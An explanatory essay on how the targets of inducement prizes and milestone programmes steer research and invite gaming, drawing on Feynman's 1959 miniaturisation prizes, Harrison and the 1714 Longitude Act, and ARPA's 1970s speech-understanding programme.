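# How the targets of prize challenges steer research and invite gaming

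## What a prize target is and how it can go wrong

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever meets a stated goal. Governments have used such prizes for centuries. The usual early example is Britain's Longitude Act of 1714, which promised money for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Their use declined in the early twentieth century, as patents and research grants became the normal ways to pay for invention, and revived from the 1990s onwards. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, cites figures from the consultancy McKinsey on prizes of $100,000 or more. Inducement prizes made up 3 per cent of the total purse before 1991 and 78 per cent between 1991 and 2007. The rest went to recognition prizes such as the Nobel, which reward past work. Sponsors now also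 offer inducement prizes for artificial intelligence (AI).

Prizes are one of several ways to encourage invention. A grant-maker pays a chosen researcher for their effort, whatever the result, while a buyer contracts a chosen supplier to do specified work. A patent gives the inventor a temporary monopoly, and customers decide what the invention is worth. The sponsor of a prize pays only for a result, so they must describe it beforehand but need not guess who will produce it or how. The economist Brian Wright compared these arrangements in 1983, and *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* by Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs and runs prizes, summarises his findings. He found that prizes do better than patents when the sponsor knows a good deal about the invention's cost and its value to society, and worse when the sponsor knows little, while grants and contracts suit routine work with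 a high chance of success.

A prize's target specification, or target, is the set of written conditions for winning. Its purpose is what the sponsor wants the prize to bring about. A target can only approximate a purpose, because the sponsor is trying to describe something that does not exist yet. Capability goals and milestone programmes have the same difficulty. A capability goal is a public statement that an AI system will reach a named level of ability, with or without a prize. In a milestone programme, continued public funding depends on reaching stated targets by stated dates.

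### The parts of a target

Two small prizes from 1959 are useful examples because each target fits in a sentence. That December, the physicist Richard Feynman gave an after-dinner lecture on miniaturization to the American Physical Society in California. According to the transcript, *Feynman's Talk*, he ended by offering $1,000 to the first person to shrink the text of a book page by a factor of 25,000. He wanted to offer another $1,000 for a tiny electric motor, if he could find a wording that avoided "a mess of arguments about definitions".

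| Part of the target | The motor | The page |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Outside dimensions of a working motor | Reduction in the linear scale of the text |
| Threshold | A cube 1/64 inch (0.4 mm) on a side | 1/25,000 of the original |
| Test conditions | It rotates under outside control; lead-in wires do not count towards the size | An electron microscope can read it |
| Eligibility | Anyone | Anyone |
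| Judge | Feynman, by default | Feynman, by default |
| Deadline | None | None |

The measure is what the judge assesses, and the threshold is the level an entrant must reach. Test conditions specify the circumstances in which the measurement counts. In a software contest they often include a hidden test set, made up of items that entrants never see, so that a high score reflects ability rather than fitting to known items. Eligibility rules determine who may enter and with what resources. A sponsor can base the decision on measurement alone or add a judgement clause, a condition such as "practicable and useful" that leaves part of the decision to the judge's opinion. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) divides prize design as a whole more coarsely, into specifications, incentives, qualification rules and the governance of the award.

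A sponsor can pay the first person to reach a set mark, as Feynman did with both of his prizes, or whoever has done best by a given date. Challenge Works associates the first kind of contest with speed, and the second with quality and novelty but more complicated judging. A commenter on the forum version of *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* argues that the goal can stay fairly vague if the date is fixed, though the sponsor may find that nobody has produced anything good by then. The commenter adds that an offer for reaching a fixed mark can stand for decades, but only if the goal is clear and objective from the start.

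The sponsor of a prize with no closing date may also have to pay it at any time. By the end of 1960 Feynman had married and bought a house, and no longer had a spare $1,000. Caltech's magazine published a plea on his behalf, asking anyone trying to write small to take their time.

### What Feynman's money bought

In November 1960, William McLellan, an engineer in Pasadena, brought Feynman a working motor he had built over two and a half months of lunch hours. Engineering & Science (1960), the Caltech magazine, reported that it had 13 parts, weighed 250 micrograms, and was made with a microscope, a watchmaker's lathe and a toothpick. Before looking at it, Feynman told McLellan that he had never set up the prize. That night his conscience began to bother him, because the motor was "exactly what he had asked for", and he sent McLellan a cheque.

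No new method of manufacture came out of it. Whether that makes the prize a failure depends on what Feynman wanted, and later retellings are more definite about that than the original. Nanowerk's *Ten things you should know about nanotechnology* describes him as hoping to stimulate new fabrication technology and being dismayed when a man with tweezers turned up. Hackaday's *Building The Feynman Motor That Fits Through A Sewing Needle’s Eye* (2025) also describes an expectation that the motor would require new manufacturing methods. Feynman attached no such condition when he made the offer. He had been thinking about methods, and earlier in the lecture he described remote-controlled hands that would build hands a quarter of their size, which would build smaller ones, until a billion tiny lathes were working in parallel. But he introduced the idea of competitions as fun, and he closed by predicting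 that both prizes would find claimants soon, which suggests he didn't think a new branch of manufacturing had to come first.

Whether Feynman's prize worked depends on what he wanted from it. If he wanted a new way of making small things, he set the threshold too loosely, because a patient craftsman could just reach the required size. If he wanted people to try making small things at all, the offer worked rather well, because for most of 1960 would-be winners kept bringing him motors that were too big.

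The page prize was not won until 1985, when Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, used a beam of electrons to write the opening page of *A Tale of Two Cities* in a square 5.9 micrometres on a side. He drew the letters in lines 25 nanometres wide, 3,600 times finer than the motor's rotor shaft, which is 90 micrometres thick by Hackaday's account of building one. No hand tool works at that scale, so the page prize required a different kind of tool, as, according to the legend, the motor prize was meant to.

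It did not create the tool, however. According to *Tiny Tale Gets Grand* (Engineering & Science, 1986), Newman had already designed his electron-beam system for a doctorate on making chips and very small devices, and was looking for an arbitrary pattern to test it on. The US Army was funding the work. Researchers in Germany had written with an electron beam within months of Feynman's lecture, in which he had sketched a version of the idea. In *Feynman's incentive prizes* (2011), Newman's supervisor, Pease, remarked that prize money rarely pays for the research but does provide an incentive.

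In this case, the incentive led to about a month of hard work on legibility. Newman and Pease found text harder than they had expected, and the requirement of a whole page mattered because it ruled out an isolated scratch. Feynman wrote to Newman that others had made marks as small or smaller, but nobody had tried to print an entire page. That also suggests the 26-year wait was partly due to neglect. Newman only heard of the prize because a fellow student had come across the lecture. He told Kornei (2016), in *The Beginning of Nanotechnology at the 1959 APS Meeting*, that he and Pease then waited to contact Feynman until they felt sure of meeting "the spirit of the challenge".

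### Steering, narrow solutions, gaming and cheating

People who complain that a prize "went wrong" can mean quite different things, and it helps to keep four words apart.

Steering is the effect of a target on which problems and methods researchers choose. Feynman's target steered the many inventors who came to his laboratory, and there was nothing wrong with that, since a sponsor whose target doesn't affect these choices has wasted the money.

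A narrow solution is an honest entry that meets the target but does little beyond the test conditions. McLellan's motor was a narrow solution on the more ambitious reading of Feynman's purpose. It met every condition and he was open about how he built it, but the technique led to no notable advances.

Gaming a target means meeting its wording in a way that its author would not have accepted as serving its purpose. As far as the record shows, nobody gamed Feynman's prizes, but the motor target had a loophole. Feynman excluded the lead-in wires from the size limit, which was sensible because a motor needs a supply of current. An entrant could have moved half the working parts outside the cube and called them wiring. Feynman was presumably worried about this sort of argument over definitions.

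Gaming a prize means exploiting its stated rules without breaking them, whereas cheating breaks them, for instance by putting an oversized motor under the microscope and lying about the magnification.

Cheating, gaming and narrow solutions need different remedies. A sponsor needs inspection and penalties to deal with cheating. Gaming calls for better wording or a judge with some discretion, but a sponsor who rewrites the rules partway through may lose entrants' trust and drive some of them away. An entrant with a narrow solution has done nothing wrong, so the sponsor can only pay the prize and set a harder target next time. Narrow solutions are hard to distinguish from gaming because the difference depends on what whoever wrote the target would have accepted, and sponsors seldom record that before they see the entry.

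### Why effort follows the measure

A target can distort entrants' work even when they act honestly. The standard account is *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991), which models a principal who pays an agent for work with several dimensions, only some of which the principal can measure. Its opening illustration is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

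If the two kinds of work compete for the agent's time, a higher reward for one raises the opportunity cost of working on the other. The principal can then do better by offering weak incentives, or a plain salary, even though stronger incentives could increase the measured work. MIT Sloan reported that Bengt Holmström, lecturing as a Nobel laureate in 2016, summarized the problem this way: "quantity is easy to measure, quality is harder".

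A toy example shows the size of the effect. Suppose an entrant has ten units of effort to divide between a measured quality, say the speed of a machine, and an unmeasured one, say how easily a factory could produce it. Returns diminish, so that *m* units spent on speed earn the entrant √*m* from customers, and the remaining 10 − *m* units, spent on ease of production, earn √(10 − *m*). Now a sponsor offers a prize for the fastest machine by a certain date. Extra speed improves the odds of winning, so the prize adds *P* × √*m* to what the entrant can expect. The entrant therefore maximises

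(1 + *P*)√*m* + √(10 − *m*).

At the best split, one more unit of effort is worth the same on either side, so *m* / (10 − *m*) = (1 + *P*)².

| Prize strength *P* | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | Value to a sponsor who cares equally about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no prize) | 5 | 5 | √5 + √5 = 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | √8 + √2 = 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | √9 + √1 = 4.00 |

If total effort stays at ten units, a bigger prize makes the machine more lopsided and leaves the sponsor with less. But a prize usually draws in more effort. With a nine-to-one split, the sponsor breaks even once total effort reaches 12.5 units, an increase of a quarter, and gains beyond that.

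But that calculation holds only if speed can make up for a machine that is hard to produce. If the machine is only as good as its weaker quality, the sponsor needs five units of effort on each, and an entrant who splits effort nine to one would have to put in fifty units altogether to reach five on the neglected quality. A partial measure therefore does much more harm when the result is useless without the missing quality than when that quality is a nice extra.

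A fixed threshold works a little differently. Suppose the sponsor pays a lump sum to anyone who puts eight units' worth of speed into the machine. An entrant who shifts from an even split to eight and two loses 0.23 in custom (4.47 less 4.24), so any sure prize worth more than that is enough to cause the shift. Raising the prize further changes nothing, because the sponsor pays nothing extra for speed beyond the threshold. The size of the distortion therefore depends on where the threshold is set, provided the prize is large enough to make reaching it worthwhile.

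*A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) applies the multitask idea to prizes. In its model, the sponsor can measure and pay for only some of the tasks that go into an invention, and a combination of cash and patent rights then works best. The cash rewards measured performance, while the patent gives the winner a reason to care about everything customers will notice. In the example above, the return on ease of production comes entirely from customers. If the sponsor requires the winner to give the design to the public, that return disappears and the entrant puts all ten units into speed. However, a patent protects only those unmeasured qualities that somebody will pay for.

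Holmström's other remedy, weaker incentives, is harder to apply to prizes because a smaller purse may not weaken the incentive much. Kudymowa and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the cash on offer and the innovative activity that followed, and some evidence that prestige matters more. McLellan and Newman both said, in effect, that the problem itself motivated them. A famous sponsor may therefore unintentionally create a very strong incentive even with a modest purse.

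Goodhart's law describes a related problem. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The multitask model concerns what even a perfectly accurate measure can leave out, whereas Goodhart's law concerns the link between the measure and the thing it stands for. Before 1959, anyone who owned a working motor 1/64 inch across would very probably have had a remarkable new way of making things. Once there was a prize for the motor itself, an engineer had a reason to spend lunch hours building one without developing any such method.

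### How much anyone knows about prizes

The theory of prizes is better developed than the evidence on them. Kudymowa and colleagues found only a few studies that convincingly estimated what would have happened without the prize. Only one of these estimated how inducement prizes affect the amount of innovation, using English agricultural prizes from 1839 to 1939. Most of the other evidence consists of case histories, which they consider often misleading. Challenge Works, which has designed and run more than 100 prizes, also describes "a lack of robust empirical evidence" on whether prizes work. The evidence is weak partly because sponsors tailor each prize to its problem, which makes prizes hard to compare. Kudymowa and colleagues also suspect that prizes that failed or went unnoticed attract fewer studies.

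A case history can establish what the target was and what entrants built, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would have built anyway. Feynman's lecture shows how influence can be overestimated. Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, found little evidence that the lecture launched nanotechnology, though many people credit it with doing so. He found seven citations of it in scientific journals from the 1960s and 1970s. Leading figures in the field, including both inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, the instrument with which physicists first moved single atoms, told him that the lecture had not influenced their work. One of them, Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard, doubted that many people had ever done a particular experiment because of it, but made an exception for the challenge to build a tiny motor.

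## The Longitude Act of 1714: a precise threshold and a clause left to judgement

Unlike Feynman, Parliament stated its purpose in writing: the preamble to the Longitude Act, transcribed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 1*, lists the safety and speed of voyages, the preservation of ships and lives, British trade and the honour of the kingdom. Sailors could find their latitude, or position north or south, but not their longitude. In 1707 about 2,000 men had died off the Isles of Scilly when a fleet mistook its course home. According to the preamble, mathematicians already knew several methods that were "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice", so Parliament was mainly paying for somebody to make one of them work.

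The extract in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* sets out rewards of £10,000 for finding longitude to within 60 geographical (roughly, nautical) miles, £15,000 for 40 miles and £20,000 for 30. The test was a voyage from Great Britain to the West Indies. Anyone could enter, with any method, and there was no closing date. The method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea", and Parliament named 24 Commissioners as judges. *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) points out that Parliament never intended them to form a standing committee. They first met formally in 1737, and only later became known as the Board of Longitude.

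### Thirty miles in seconds

The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes. A navigator can find local time from the Sun, and if he also knows the time at the port he left, the difference gives his longitude. A clock that is four minutes wrong puts his position out by one degree, or 60 miles at the equator. The top reward allowed an error of half a degree, which is two minutes on the clock. Contemporaries reckoned a West Indies passage at six weeks, so the clock could gain or lose an average of just under 2.9 seconds a day.

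| Reward | Distance | Longitude | Clock error on arrival | Average error per day over 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 60 miles | 1° | 240 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
| £15,000 | 40 miles | ⅔° | 160 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| £20,000 | 30 miles | ½° | 120 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

If the clock gains exactly ten seconds a day and the navigator knows this, he can subtract the gain without losing accuracy. Only departures from the known rate count as errors, so the result of a trial depends on who states the rate and when, which became a matter of dispute.

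The other serious method, lunar distances, used the Moon as a clock, since it moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour. A navigator measured the angle between the Moon and the Sun or a star, took their heights above the horizon, and looked up in printed tables the time at which an observer at Greenwich would see the same angle. Because the Moon moves so slowly, an error of one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) puts the longitude out by about half a degree, the whole margin allowed for the £20,000 prize.

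That last figure comes from the clockmaker Harrison, who was hostile to the method, in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767). He added that the Moon was too near the Sun for six days a month, and that on another thirteen the navigator needed a star and a visible horizon at night, which was "next to impossible". Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) notes in the method's favour that it was much cheaper than a chronometer and that the heavens do not break down.

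### Who paid for the two routes

John Harrison was a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker. His first sea clock, H1, helped him show that his ship was 60 miles off course on the way home from a trial at Lisbon in 1736. The Commissioners met the next year and granted him £500 to build a better clock, at a time when the Astronomer Royal earned £100 a year. He abandoned H2 because its design was flawed, then spent 19 years on H3. By 1760 his grants came to £4,000, according to *The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017).

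Public money also supported the lunar method. An Act of 1765 rewarded the German mathematician Tobias Mayer for his tables of the Moon's motion, and his widow Mary wrote to claim the money. The Board also paid for the yearly *Nautical Almanac*, which gave navigators the positions they needed. Harrison put public spending on the lunar method at £6,600 by 1767, and complained that nobody had properly tested the method.

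Historians disagree about how much the £20,000 itself achieved. The Works in Progress essay argues that it did little and credits the grants instead, because the Commissioners waited 23 years for a worthy candidate and Mayer was not yet born when Parliament made the offer. Burton and Nicholas (2017) compiled a dataset of chronometer inventors, and argue in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* that the prize did draw in key inventors, while progress payments helped to fund the research. An earlier version under the same title (Nicholas, 2015) reports that the timing of those payments had no systematic influence on who entered or patented. Both findings can be true if the grants mostly supported people already at work.

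Harrison's case suggests that the target steered him, whatever first interested him in clocks. MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem* describes how he learned in London in 1730 exactly what he had to do to win. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, he aimed for a portable clock accurate to three seconds a day, almost exactly the figure in the bottom row of the table.

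### Two voyages

Harrison's fourth timekeeper, H4, looked like a large pocket watch and ticked five times a second. His son William took it to Jamaica in November 1761. The Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude* gives its error there as five seconds, or 1¼ minutes of longitude, after allowing 2⅔ seconds a day for its rate of gain or loss. Over six weeks that allowance comes to 112 seconds, nearly the whole margin for the top reward, so the result depended heavily on whether the judges accepted it. The 1810 Encyclopaedia Britannica gives an error of 1 minute 54 seconds, a little over 28 miles, for the whole voyage out and back.

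The Commissioners refused the reward. By Harrison's account, they appointed three people to do the calculations, would not let him name anyone to check them, and withheld the workings for three years. When the House of Commons obtained the papers, he found that two of the calculations proved nothing and the third favoured him. His complaint about secrecy is fair, but if two of the three calculations were inconclusive, the Commissioners also had a good reason to repeat the trial. According to Ocean Navigator, H4's true performance on that first voyage is still unknown. The Commissioners advanced Harrison £2,500 and asked for a second trial.

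Harrison tried to settle the terms beforehand. He asked for a line in the sailing instructions confirming that he would get his reward without further trouble if the watch succeeded. Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, told Harrison's son William that this would be "mere Tautology".

For the second trial, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne went ahead to Barbados to determine the island's longitude from observations of Jupiter's moons, so that the judges could check the watch against it. William followed with H4 in March 1764. The Captain Cook Society gives the watch's error after seven weeks as 34.4 seconds, while the Naval Historical Society of Australia gives 38.4 seconds, or 9.6 miles. Both are about a third of the error the strictest tier allowed. In February 1765 the Board agreed that the watch had kept time within that limit.

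### The Act of 1765

At the Board's request, Parliament then split the reward in May 1765. Harrison would get the first £10,000 once he had explained the watch under oath and handed over his timekeepers. He would get the rest, less what the Board had already paid him, after proof that H4 could be reproduced. That August he took H4 apart in front of Maskelyne and six appointed experts, and collected the first half.

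The target for the second half of the prize was much worse than the original one. Harrison had to make more watches, but the Act did not state how many or how the Board would test them. He reports that the Board took seven months to settle the number and eleven more to propose a trial of ten months with Maskelyne at Greenwich and two on a ship at anchor off Kent. The Board would not promise to accept the result. Harrison also objected, rightly, that the trial could prove only that a man who had made one machine could make another like it. The Board wanted to know whether other people could make the watch, and a second one from the same workshop would have been little evidence of that.

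Meanwhile Maskelyne, by now Astronomer Royal, tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months from May 1766. He concluded that it could not be relied on to keep longitude within a degree over six weeks. H4 was gaining nearly 20 seconds a day. Harrison replied that he had altered its rate while he had it in pieces, and that Maskelyne should have measured the new rate first. Over one six-week stretch the watch gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, or 16.9 seconds a day. Uncorrected, that is an error of almost three degrees of longitude. Harrison claimed that, once corrected for this rate, the watch kept within the limits in any six weeks, except in hard frosts and in positions that no ship would put it in. But he had calculated the rate from some of the same readings he was using to vindicate the watch, whereas a navigator has to know the rate before he sails.

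### Moved goalposts or an unmet condition

In popular accounts, the Board cheated Harrison. He read the Act as giving the Commissioners discretion over development grants but making the voyage the final test for the main reward. He asked why Parliament had specified a trial at all if the Commissioners could add conditions afterwards. The Board could have replied that the Act also asked for a method that was practicable and useful, which would have been unnecessary if the voyage settled everything. The Oxford University Press essay describes the Commissioners as worried that the result of a single voyage might reflect luck or one man's exceptional skill.

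Siegel (2009), in *Law and Longitude*, considered how a court might have ruled and found the Board's interpretation of the statute reasonable. The Act's title also supports the Board, because "discover" then also meant "disclose". A watch whose workings only the Harrisons understood was arguably not yet a discovery in that sense.

The record supports Harrison more strongly on timing. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, a new set of Commissioners with a changed agenda began to worry about replication around the time of the Barbados trial and the Greenwich tests. By then Harrison had been receiving the Board's grants for more than 25 years. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) finds that the Board hardened its stance through legislation, which also ruled out the court ruling Harrison said he wanted. The conversation with Sandwich also supports Harrison's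 case, though the account comes from Harrison's own pamphlet.

He is less convincing on bias. Maskelyne did favour the lunar method, and a sponsor should not have put him in sole charge of testing its rival. Harrison alleged that Maskelyne also had a financial interest in the lunar method. But Maskelyne joined the Board only in 1765, after it had rejected the Jamaica result, and the same Board certified that H4 had met the strictest limit at Barbados. Siegel found no improper bias against Harrison's method, and Harrison himself thought most of the Commissioners "perfectly innocent". Cambridge Digital Library warns that the Board's minutes from 1765 onwards often rest on Maskelyne's own notes, so the archive is not neutral either.

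The evidence mostly favours the Board on whether H4 was useful in practice. Harrison hoped that watches like it might cost £100 within a few years, and perhaps £70 or £80 with a simpler mechanism. Even £70 was most of a year's pay for the Astronomer Royal. Another watchmaker, Thomas Mudge, told the Commons that he could make them as well as Harrison could, and Larcum Kendall did make a copy, which went on James Cook's second voyage in 1772. But H4 never went into regular production. Chronometers came into wide use only around 1800, after John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw had developed a simpler and quite different design. They did eventually change ocean sailing routes, according to research excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The importance of the chronometer* (2025), so the purpose in the preamble was achievable, although one excellent watch had not been enough to achieve it.

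### What the clause was worth

H4 might have been a narrow solution, and the accuracy threshold could not have revealed that, because a ship's position on arrival did not show what the watch cost or whether anyone else could build it. Without the judgement clause, the Commissioners would have owed Harrison £20,000 for a single watch and had no way to make him explain it.

An entrant cannot aim at a condition that the judges work out only after seeing the entry. The same complaint recurs in government AI contests such as South Korea's. The Commissioners could have told Harrison in 1737, when they first paid him, that they would want copies by other makers at a stated price. He might then have designed for manufacture much sooner. He eventually worked on this problem and asked to borrow H4 back so that other workmen could copy the parts and he could find out which expensive ones to leave out.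 The Board refused because it had promised the watch to Kendall as a model.

Patents were a gentler way to make designs public. The 1714 Act allowed winners to take them out, and Burton and Nicholas found that chronometer inventors often did. They argue that patents promoted disclosure, which adds to Galasso and colleagues' case for combining cash with patent rights. Harrison instead had to disclose his design under oath, and the Board published his drawings while still withholding half the reward.

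He appealed to George III and to Parliament, which paid him in 1773, when he was 80. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* records that Parliament then rewrote the criteria for future claimants. The new Act, in 1774, also halved the rewards. By the end of the decade Mudge had timekeepers of his own to enter and was objecting to how the Board tested them.

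## ARPA's speech understanding programme, 1971-1976: a target that omitted a key variable

In 1971, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) launched a programme to build computers that could understand spoken sentences. Its target had about a dozen conditions, most of which an engineer could check. It left less to interpretation than the target Parliament gave the Longitude Commissioners, which had one measured threshold and a vague clause.

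According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to laboratories it chose, and intended to continue for another five. The programme was not a prize, but it resembled a milestone programme because the laboratories shared a target and a deadline and could lose future funding.

### From 10,000 words to 1,000

Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. In Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), Bill Woods of the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) recalls that the original requirements also included real-time operation and noisy input, and that all of them were to be met within three years. The experts said no, but they thought more reasonable objectives had a good chance of success in five years.

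A study group led by Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote those objectives. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces them along with the final results. The table compares the objectives with the performance of Harpy, the most successful system, also from Carnegie Mellon.

| Condition | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
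|---|---|---|
| Speakers | "Many", cooperative, with a General American accent | Three men and two women |
| Setting | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Tuning | Slight, for each speaker | 20 training sentences each |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words, slightly selected | 1,011 words |
| Language | Highly artificial syntax, highly constrained task | Requests to a document-retrieval system |
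| Accuracy | Less than 10% semantic error | 5% |
| Speed | A few times real time on a machine running 100 million instructions a second | 28 million instructions per second of speech |

The speech also had to be connected, without pauses between words. For Hearsay-II, which was developed alongside Harpy, a semantic error was a database query that differed from the one the system would have sent if it had recognised every word correctly. Mistaking "a" for "the" therefore did not count as a semantic error if the query was the same.

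The study group had a good reason to allow an artificial syntax. Woods described experiments in which people tried to read speech from spectrograms, which plot the energy in a sound at each frequency over time. They got about a quarter of the sounds wrong, even when they could offer several possibilities. They identified 96 per cent of the words when a computer looked up words that fitted their partial readings and they used their own sense of which words went together. Knowledge of the language could evidently make up for much of what was missing from the sound. But a system's designers could supply that knowledge either by teaching the machine more about English or by giving it a simpler language with less to know.

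### How a grammar makes listening easier

Erman and colleagues illustrate Harpy with a grammar of seven words. Every sentence is either "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". If any word could appear in any position, there would be 7⁴ = 2,401 four-word strings, but the grammar allows only four. Every sentence starts with "please", so Harpy cannot get the first word wrong, and after that it never has to choose between more than two words.

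The branching factor measures this freedom as the average number of words the grammar allows next, taken over all the ways a sentence can begin. In the toy grammar it is just under two. The 1971 target fixed the vocabulary size but set no minimum branching factor, so a 1,000-word system could have anywhere from a handful to a thousand alternatives at each step.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each wrong word the grammar allows has a 1 in 4,000 chance of matching the sound better than the right word does. If the branching factor is *b*, each word has *b* − 1 rivals, and a seven-word sentence has 7(*b* − 1). The machine gets the whole sentence right with probability

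(1 − 1/4,000)^(7(*b* − 1)).

| Branching factor, with the same 1,000 words | Sentences wrong |
|---|---|
| 33 | 5% |
| 61 | 10% |
| 105 | 17% |
| 196 | 29% |
| 1,000 (no grammar) | 83% |

The same machine, with the same ability to tell words apart, would comfortably meet the target at the top of the table and miss it badly at the bottom. The exact figures mean little because some real words are easier to confuse than others, but the trend is right.

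The builders of Hearsay-II tested the effects of vocabulary size and grammar on 34 sentences. With 250 words and a tight grammar, the system got two sentences wrong. With 1,011 words and the same type of grammar, it got four wrong. With 250 words and a looser grammar, it got seven wrong and took roughly three times as long on the sentences it got right. The sample is small, but it suggests that the tightness of the grammar, which the target omitted, mattered at least as much as the vocabulary size ARPA had bargained over.

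An average is also not enough to describe a grammar. In the same experiment, the 1,011-word language allowed more choices per word on average than the loosest 250-word one, yet produced fewer errors. Erman and colleagues suggest that most of its choices fell in a few places in the sentence, while those in the smaller language were spread more evenly. A designer could therefore reach 1,000 words without making recognition much harder, by adding hundreds of authors' names that could appear only after "by".

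### Four systems and three tasks

Four systems reached the final tests in 1976. Carnegie Mellon entered Harpy and Hearsay-II, BBN entered HWIM (short for "Hear What I Mean"), and the System Development Corporation (SDC) entered the fourth. A fifth system, from the Stanford Research Institute, had only a simulated front end, so it could not be compared with the others.

| System | Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Test sentences | Semantic error |
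|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Document retrieval | 1,011 | 33 | 184 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | Document retrieval | 1,011 | 33 | 22 | 9% |
| Hearsay-II, looser grammar | Document retrieval | 1,011 | 46 | not stated separately | 26% |
| HWIM | Travel planning | 1,097 | 196 | 124 | 56% |
| SDC | Data retrieval | 1,000 | 105 | 54 | 76% |

The four systems had vocabularies of almost the same size, and vocabulary was the target's only measure of language size. But BBN's system, HWIM, had to choose among about six times as many words at each step as Harpy did. BBN and SDC also did not use the training sentences that the rules allowed for each speaker. The toy model above suggests that a recogniser as good as Harpy would have missed the target by a wide margin on BBN's task, though it would still have made about half as many errors as HWIM. Branching does not explain everything, because SDC's system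 had a narrower grammar than BBN's and did worse.

Hearsay-II is the clearest case, since it met the accuracy condition with a simple grammar but failed it with a more complex one, using the same vocabulary. Its passing error rate of nine per cent came from two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third mistake would have made it fail, at 14 per cent. The target did not state how many sentences a test needed. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, reports 16 per cent semantic error with the simple grammar on about 100 sentences of training data, which would have been a failure.

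Only Harpy and Hearsay-II are directly comparable, because they ran the same task on the same test data. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, concede that Harpy was more accurate and faster, and that only Harpy clearly met the specification. They also found no agreed way to adjust for the difficulty of different languages. Their paper gives a branching factor of 10 in one place and 33 in another for what appears to be the same grammar. In 1971 Newell's group would have struggled to write a precise condition on language difficulty, but it could have required every laboratory to use the same grammar and test sentences.

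### One network and a beam

Most of the competing systems divided the work among separate programs. In Hearsay-II, one program identified possible syllables, another possible words and another possible phrases, and they exchanged these results through a shared "blackboard". Harpy's designers instead built nearly all of its knowledge into a single network before it processed any speech.

They first turned the grammar into a network of words in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence. A compiler then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the 1,011-word task, the finished network had 15,000 nodes, each labelled with a speech sound, and took 13 hours of computer time to build.

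To recognise a sentence, Harpy cut the sound into short segments and worked through them from left to right. At each segment it extended its routes, scored how well each matched the sound so far, and dropped any that scored too far below the best. The remaining routes formed a "beam", which widened when several interpretations had close scores and narrowed when one was clearly ahead. Harpy typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the nodes. Because the search took little computation, Harpy could keep a doubtful route long enough to check it against later sounds, whereas Hearsay-II had to discard routes sooner and sometimes lost the right one.

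However, Harpy could not interpret a sentence outside its network. Reddy contrasts it with Hearsay-II, which he and his colleagues had designed to respond sensibly even when a speaker strayed from the expected language. He also acknowledges that Harpy's design needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, the number Roberts had asked for.

By the definitions used for Feynman's motor, Harpy was a narrow solution and not a case of gaming. The target explicitly permitted a highly artificial syntax, and Newell seems to have taken Harpy seriously, since he went on to analyse it as a possible model of how people understand speech. (He was also a colleague of the winners, so he was hardly a neutral judge.)

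### A success that ended the programme

Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. But the National Research Council reports that some researchers and ARPA managers thought it had failed. According to the Council, nobody had worked out the full details of testing at the start, and an argument followed over how the tests were handled. ARPA did not fund the second five years.

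J.C.R. Licklider, who had served on the advisory board, later judged that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device", which fits both views. A sponsor who wants to talk to a computer will not be very impressed by one that understands only requests for documents in a fixed set of phrases, however low its error rate.

The missing variable probably wasn't the only reason ARPA's funding ended. In November 1975, ten months before Harpy's first demonstration, the ARPA officer who opened the Washington workshop warned that funding had reached "a very strained point" and that ARPA would probably find it hard to keep paying at the same level. A tougher target might not have saved the programme, and it might have left ARPA with no success to report, since only Harpy met even the easier target.

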